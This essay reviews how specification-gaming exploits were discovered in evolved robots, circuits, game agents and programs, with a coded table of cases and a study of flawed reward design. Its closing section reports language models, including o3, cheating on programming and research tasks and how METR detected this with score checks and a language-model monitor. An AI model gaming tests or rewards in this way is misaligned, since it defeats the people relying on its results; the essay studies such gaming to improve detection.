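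The size of the drop in performance is a less reliable sign of an exploit. A small modelling error can make a two-legged robot fall at the first step, while a controller that gets only part of its score from an exploit may perform almost as well after it is moved.

In *The Transferability Approach*, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013) proposed that high scores in simulation often conflict with successful transfer to a robot, because the best controllers in simulation tend to exploit whatever the simulator models badly. They therefore made transfer a second objective, and their algorithm looks for controllers that score well in simulation and behave similarly on the robot.

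Measuring this for every candidate would take as long as evolving on the robot. *Crossing the Reality Gap*, a shorter paper by the same three researchers (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013), describes a function that takes a description of a solution and returns a score for how far to trust the simulator. The algorithm learns this function from a small number of real trials. In experiments with a wheeled robot and a four-legged one, it needed only about ten trials on the physical robot to find controllers that worked well and transferred well.

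As an invented example, suppose gait A covers 120 centimetres in simulation and 40 on the robot, while gait B covers 90 and 80. Ordinary evolution selects A. After trying both on the robot, the algorithm predicts that gaits resembling A will transfer poorly and searches more among those resembling B. It can do this without anyone knowing why A fails. A may exploit a bug in the simulated ground contact, or it may just be sensitive to friction. The method avoids both kinds of failure, but anyone who wants to repair the simulator still has to find the cause.

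### Fireballs that never formed

People wrote the simulators used in these robot experiments. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) instead trained an agent in a simulator that a neural network had learned from recordings of a video game. In the game, based on the shooter Doom, monsters at the far end of a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100.

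The network learned from recordings of random play to predict what would happen next. At each step it assigned probabilities to a range of possible futures, and the program drew one. A setting called temperature controlled how random the draw was. At a low temperature the program nearly always chose the most likely future, while at a high temperature it often chose less likely ones.

In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting. It could also move in ways that made fireballs fade as they formed. Movement has no such effect in the real game. The network had only learned which pictures tend to follow which, and certain movements led it to predict a future without fireballs. The agent also received the network's internal state as input, which made such movements easier to find.

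Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at several temperatures and then tested them in the real game. The average scores were:

| Temperature | Learned simulator | Real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random averaged 210 in the real game, slightly more than either of the two agents that had nearly perfect scores in the simulator.

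These two rows are mostly evidence of a broken simulator, although they look like the strongest evidence of an exploit. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters didn't shoot, no matter what the agent did, so it could survive without any trick and had no opportunity to learn to dodge. By contrast, the agent that put out fireballs by moving in a particular way was exploiting the simulator.

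Raising the temperature made the simulator less predictable, so an agent could no longer rely on a particular movement to prevent a fireball. It had to learn to dodge, and that skill carried over to the real game. At a temperature of 1.30, the simulator was so erratic that agents learned less. The Khepera results were similar in that both too little and too much randomness did harm.

In the Khepera experiment, the noise level that produced the best behaviour also gave the closest match between simulation and reality, which Jakobi and colleagues thought was probably a coincidence. In the fireball game, the simulated and real scores were closest at a temperature of 1.30, where they differed by 21 points, but the agent that did best in the real game was trained at 1.15. A researcher who chose the temperature with the smallest gap would have picked an agent that survived for about 30% less time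 than the best one.

Ha and Schmidhuber do not say whether a score or a replay first alerted them to the missing fireballs. A replay from the learned simulator would have shown the agent surviving while the monsters stood there without shooting, which would have looked wrong only to someone who knew the game.

Robotics researchers now routinely use a precaution called domain randomisation. They randomly vary the friction, masses and delays in the simulator during training, much as Thompson wanted to vary the chips, so that a controller cannot rely on one exact value. They still have to test the controller on a real robot to find out whether they varied the right things.

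### Exploits that survive the move

A replay of a simulated run reproduces the effects of any flaw in the simulator, such as too little noise or a bug that creates energy, and the movement can still look entirely natural. Running the controller on a robot replaces the simulator's calculations with real physics, so it can expose flaws that nobody suspected.

It is much less useful against a badly chosen objective. The toppling robot would score just as well on a real floor, since gravity works there too, and so would a real robot hand that blocked a real camera's view of an object. In both cases, the simulation might match reality very closely. Such a behaviour would even score higher on Koos and colleagues' second objective than a genuine walking gait that transferred less well.

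A move also leaves some conditions unchanged. Layzell's early circuits would have passed a test in another building if he had taken the oscilloscope along and left it connected. When Thompson moved his circuit across the chip, it still had the same power supply and batch of silicon, which may be one reason the loss was only 7%.

Hardware trials can also miss rare failures, because they are slow and researchers can run only a few. The flaw may also exist in the new setting, as it did for the player who reported seeing Q\*bert's flashing cubes on his own console.

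## What gave each exploit away, and how much depended on seeing it

The circuits and robots that failed when moved complete a varied set of cases. Across the whole set, people rarely wrote down what first looked wrong.

Lehman and colleagues describe five more cases. In the video game NERO, robots evolve during play, and players build walls so that the robots learn to walk around them. The robots instead evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and let them climb the walls. In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students' programs played a form of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many matches by choosing a square so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed.

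The other three are designs. An evolved lens system outperformed the best known ones by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. A search for low-energy arrangements of carbon put all the atoms at the same point in space. A program that worked out underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions produced layouts with very high scores. The experimenters were delighted until an expert saw that the layouts were chaotic piles of rock that made no geological sense.

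### The cases side by side

In the table below, a first sign counts as known only if a source reports what made someone suspicious. The entries follow the five routes to discovery described at the start. "Number" covers scores, running times and other data, "watching" covers replays, live runs and oscilloscope traces, "inspection" includes the code around the evolved object, and "move" includes a change of surroundings.

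The diagnosis column follows the same rule. The cause of an exploit is often known even when nobody recorded how they found it. "Team" means the experimenters reported the exploit without saying which of them saw it first.

In the last column, "obvious" means an untrained viewer would easily see the exploit in one ordinary replay, "specialist" means seeing it requires the right viewpoint, expertise or instrument, and "none" means watching would not reveal it. A dagger marks five surprises that were not exploits.

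| Case | First sign | Diagnosis | Who noticed | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's falling walkers | not stated | not stated | Sims | obvious |
| Sims's twitching swimmers | not stated | not stated | Sims | specialist |
| Sims's self-colliding jumpers | not stated | not stated | Sims | specialist |
| Krčah's static towers | not stated | not stated | Krčah | obvious |
| Krčah's somersaulting poles | number: jumps nearly ten times better | watching | Krčah | obvious |
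| Cheney's vibrating robots | not stated | not stated | team | specialist |
| NERO robots on the walls | not stated | not stated | team | obvious |
| Circling racing boat | not stated | watching | Amodei | obvious |
| Circling bicycle | not stated | not stated | team | obvious |
| Paused Tetris | not stated | not stated | Murphy | obvious |
| Tic-tac-toe crashes | not stated | not stated | not stated | obvious |
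| Box surfing and rarer hide-and-seek tricks | not stated | not stated | team | specialist |
| Seekers walled into a corner | not stated | not stated | team | specialist |
| Q\*bert's flashing cubes | not stated | watching | team | specialist |
| Q\*bert's fatal jump | not stated | watching | team | specialist |
| Memorised Atari play (HyperNEAT-GGP) | not stated | later test: added randomness | Hausknecht and Stone | none |
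| Fireballs that never formed | not stated | not stated | team | specialist |
| Flipped Lego brick | not stated | not stated | team | obvious |
| Moved table | not stated | not stated | Chopra | specialist |
| Fake grasp | not stated | not stated | team | specialist |
| Arm that fooled a classifier | not stated | not stated | team | obvious |
| Avida organisms that stalled in tests | number: replication rates rose | inspection: test inputs | Ofria | none |
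| Avida organisms that did tasks half the time | number: rates kept rising | not stated | Ofria | none |
| Foragers that alternated | inspection: almost no connections | inspection: network | team | none |
| EURISKO's credit-taking heuristic | not stated | not stated | not stated | none |
| Feldt's aircraft brakes | number: near-perfect at once | inspection: simulator | Feldt | specialist |
| GenProg's empty list | not stated | not stated | not stated | none |
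| GenProg's deleted answer files | number: many sudden perfect scores | inspection: programs | not stated | none |
| GenProg's sleeping programs | not stated | not stated | not stated | none |
| GenProg's published patches | later test | later test, inspection | Qi and colleagues | none |
| Twenty-metre lens | not stated | not stated | team | specialist |
| Carbon atoms at one point | not stated | not stated | not stated | specialist |
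| Impossible rock layouts | inspection: layouts | inspection: layouts | an expert | specialist |
| Thompson's plain wires | not stated | not stated | Thompson | specialist |
| Evolved radio | watching: oscilloscope trace | test of the circuit's input | team | specialist |
| Circuits that needed the oscilloscope | move: failed without it | simulation with a resistance instead | Layzell | none |
| Khepera robot that relied on exact turns | move: hit obstacles | watching | team | specialist |
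| Khepera robot that relied on extra noise | move: crept and backed away | watching, in part | team | specialist |
| Arm with a dead motor† | number: evolution five times slower | watching | team | specialist |
| Elbow-walking robot† | number: entry that should be blank | watching | Cully | obvious |
| Doubled Avida genomes† | number: two clusters | inspection: genome lengths | journal reviewers | none |
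| Very small multiplexer† | inspection: too few rules | test of every input, inspection | team | none |
| Thompson's chip-bound circuit† | inspection: unwired cells mattered | move, in part | Thompson | none |

The first sign is known for only 12 of the 38 exploits. It was a number in five cases and a move in three. Two exploits were first noticed during an inspection, one on an oscilloscope and one in a later test. The sources contain no explicit statement that an ordinary replay was the first sign of an exploit.

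That last result depends heavily on the strict rule. Amodei probably saw the boat circling, and Murphy probably saw Tetris pause. Box surfing barely showed up in the hide-and-seek plots, so someone probably spotted it in a game. The Freiburg team may have come across both Q\*bert exploits on video. The cases of the two Khepera robots and the rock layouts could also count as "watching", since people looked at a moving robot or a picture.

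Other doubtful cases could favour numbers. A score of nearly a million may have alerted the Freiburg team to the flashing cubes, and the tic-tac-toe player's long run of wins may have made someone curious. An oscilloscope trace could count as a measurement. The totals under each reading are:

| Coding of the 38 exploits | First sign known | Number | Watching | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 12 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
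| Doubtful cases favour watching | 17 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Doubtful cases favour numbers | 14 | 8 | 0 | 6 |

So the record cannot settle whether people more often noticed exploits in the numbers or on a screen.

The visibility grades are steadier. Ten exploits are obvious, 18 take a specialist to spot, and ten cannot be seen by watching. Tetris and tic-tac-toe could reasonably be moved out of the obvious group, or both Q\*bert exploits moved into it, so between eight and 12 exploits are obvious, less than a third of the total. Hindsight may have inflated these counts.

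The table gives a first sign for only one of the ten obvious exploits, but for six of the ten that watching would not reveal. A researcher who sees a block creature topple over may not think to describe how they noticed it, whereas a puzzling number can take days to explain and makes a better story. The strict count therefore probably understates how often watching came first, because some of those cases are listed as "not stated". If people spotted all nine of the undocumented obvious exploits on a screen, and the other doubtful cases also favour watching, then watching came first in 16 of 24 cases. But this assumes that people discover obvious failures by seeing them, which is the question at issue.

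### A number first, then a replay

Krčah's somersaulting poles suggest a simple pattern, in which researchers notice a suspicious number and then find the explanation in a replay. Two of the surprises, the arm with a dead motor and the elbow-walking robot, also fit. Clune told Software Engineering Daily that Cully, first author of the walking-robot study, was dismayed to find an entry filled in that should have been blank. Cully thought he had a bug and would have to rerun weeks of experiments, until he played the video and saw the robot walking on its elbows.

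Counting the surprises, the first sign was a number in eight of the 17 cases where the first sign is known. A replay explained only three of those eight. In four others, someone had to examine test inputs, a simulator, evolved programs or genome lengths. In the eighth, Avida organisms did tasks half the time, and nobody recorded how Ofria worked out what they were doing. Feldt's aircraft did move, but a replay would probably have shown a smooth landing.

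Watching a replay is therefore just one way to investigate an unexpected number, and it works when the fault is visible in the movement. In all eight cases the number stood out because it contradicted an expectation, but the warning was a high score in only three. Ofria, for example, had designed his experiment to keep replication rates flat, and Moriarty and Miikkulainen knew how long evolution had taken before.

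All eight cases come from Lehman and colleagues' collection, however, so the pattern may partly reflect how they chose their stories.

### Where the stories come from

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They received 90 submissions and chose 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers who had left the field, forgotten the episode or found it embarrassing were less likely to reply.

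The collection includes only stories of surprise, which the paper defines as an outcome that differs significantly from what someone expected. So it is expected that every case where a number was the first clue involves a broken expectation. An odd result followed by a funny video also makes a good story, and researchers had been telling some of these for years.

Krakovna assembled her list from several earlier lists, including Lehman and colleagues' collection, and from examples that people submitted through a public form. She checks whether each example fits her definition of specification gaming. The list shows many ways an objective can go wrong, but it can't be used to calculate how often exploits occur or how people tend to find them. Her list also overlaps with Lehman and colleagues' collection, so a case that appears in both may have only one source.

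Both probably favour cases that are funny and easy to film. A clip of a burning boat circling needs almost no explanation, while GenProg's misread exit codes need several paragraphs. If people share visible exploits more, those exploits will be overrepresented even if researchers discover invisible ones just as often.

Published papers are not a fairer sample. Misevic, another of the collection's lead authors, told Software Engineering Daily that papers leave out what went wrong "at month five out of a two-year long project". An exploit is more likely to be published when the paper has to describe the researchers' remedy for it. For example, Sims's paper gives his rule for letting creatures settle, but not the moment when the exploit was discovered.

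### Exploits that nobody noticed

Collections of exploits can include only those that someone noticed. Researchers noticed some of them so late, or so much by luck, that they have very likely missed others.

GenProg's faulty patches were public for three years before Qi and colleagues checked them. People had played the game with the flashing cubes for decades, and one player remembered the colours but not the extra points. The Avida team had already analysed and written up the data containing the doubled genomes when journal reviewers noticed the two clusters.

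The GenProg check is especially informative because Qi and colleagues examined a whole set of results, not just the suspicious ones. Only five of the 414 patches were correct. That proportion doesn't carry over to robots or Atari agents, but it shows how much can go unnoticed in published work when the scores look believable.

Still, nobody can tell from late discoveries how many exploits remain hidden. These discoveries are also biased, because later researchers can only recheck a result if the original researchers kept the programs, data or recordings. Qi and colleagues could not get PAR's patches, so their work does not show whether those patches were any better.

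### Why discovery succeeded

Most of the support for the idea that discovery depended on visible failures comes from robots and games. Krčah's poles took seconds to understand once someone played the right clip. Sims routinely looked at his best creatures, and many other researchers presumably did the same without mentioning it. Someone watching the outcome on a screen can notice an exploit without suspecting anything in advance or knowing where to look in the code.

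But people also found 10 exploits that watching would not have revealed, and 18 that an untrained viewer could easily have missed. The fake grasp fooled viewers whose job was to judge the clips. Visibility also helps only if someone looks, and Krčah's method of comparing algorithms did not require anyone to look. So visibility probably explains many of the easy discoveries, but it cannot explain them all.

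Researchers caught more of the well-documented exploits by knowing what a correct result should look like than by watching the behavior. Feldt expected slow progress, and Ellefsen's team knew that a network without the necessary inputs could not identify poison. Computer experiments are also easy to repeat. A researcher can rerun an organism with new inputs, freeze one cell of a circuit or test all 2,048 inputs of a small multiplexer, and see what changes. Such tests let researchers find the cause of a suspicious result even when there was nothing to watch.

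The people running an experiment do not always have that knowledge, though. The geophysicists were pleased with their high scores until someone with experience of seismic data looked at the rocks. The GenProg team could rerun a patch for a few dollars and had the correct outputs on file, but they saw no reason to check because the success rate was believable.

Experts also seem to be worse at judging their own objectives than this explanation requires. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then watched 30 people with research experience or advanced training in the field design reward functions. All but one were students, mostly doctoral students.

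Each participant had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. At each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it could not eat while thirsty. Participants chose the learning algorithm, its settings, and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

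Booth and colleagues then calculated the best behaviour under each submitted reward function and checked whether it also served the real task. 25 of the 30 reward functions passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward function that failed to encode the task.

One participant's reward function gave the agent 1 point per step for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. This ranking of the four situations is sensible, but the policy that earns the most reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. In the smaller grid, food and water could be nine steps apart, and the chance of getting that far without becoming thirsty is only 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Staying at the water earns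 0.3 on most steps, while setting out for the food risks a long walk back with negative rewards. Most participants (83%) ranked situations this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

Trial and error did not reliably expose these mistakes. Participants tried an average of 4.1 reward functions, and about half of them spotted an error at least once and changed something in response. The food and water moved every time they trained a new agent, so a participant who got easy layouts might never have seen the failure.

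A bad result was also hard to interpret, because the fault might lie in the reward function or just in an unsuitable learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them did the real task, and changing a single setting of the algorithm changed the ranking almost completely. Of 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had rejected another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

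The study covers one toy problem and one hour of work, so the 53% figure does not apply to real projects, where people have months to find their mistakes. But more than half of the participants got the problem wrong even though the grid was simple enough to check every layout, which is rarely possible with a robot.

Discovery looks reliable partly because the table can include only exploits that were found and reported. It could look the same even if researchers had missed nine exploits for every one they found. Selective reporting also affects which kinds of exploits appear, since researchers were more likely to write down amusing failures and surprising results.

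Selection undermines any conclusion about proportions, including the claim that most exploits were easy to see. But Ofria describes how he traced the rising replication rates to his test inputs, and Layzell describes how he recognised a radio. Their descriptions would be just as informative if a thousand other exploits had gone unnoticed.

### Gaming without a picture

Recent tests of language models show that people can find gaming without seeing anything move. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, caught OpenAI's o3 cheating on programming and research tasks. In one set of tasks, METR looked for implausibly high scores and read those runs. It then read every run of the three kinds of task where this had exposed cheating, and found far more attempts, because many had failed and left no high score. In a second set,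 scores could not go above 1, so a successful cheat looked the same as honest work. METR therefore had another language model flag suspicious outputs for people to check. METR also had evidence that earlier researchers lacked, because o3 often described its tricks openly in its written output. A year later, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counts as success. It does not say how it detected the cheating in that case.

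METR also ran both detection methods on the same batch of runs from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. High scores led to three cheating runs and the language model found four, with two runs in common, which makes five in all. If the methods work independently, the language model's success with the three runs already found by score suggests that it catches two cheats in three. Its four finds would then imply a total of about

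4 ÷ (2/3) = 6

so both methods would have missed about one. With such small numbers this is only a rough guide, and a subtle cheat that fools one method may well fool the other, which would make the true total higher. Most of the older exploits came to light in a single search by the people who ran the experiment, so there is no second set of findings from which to make even this rough estimate.
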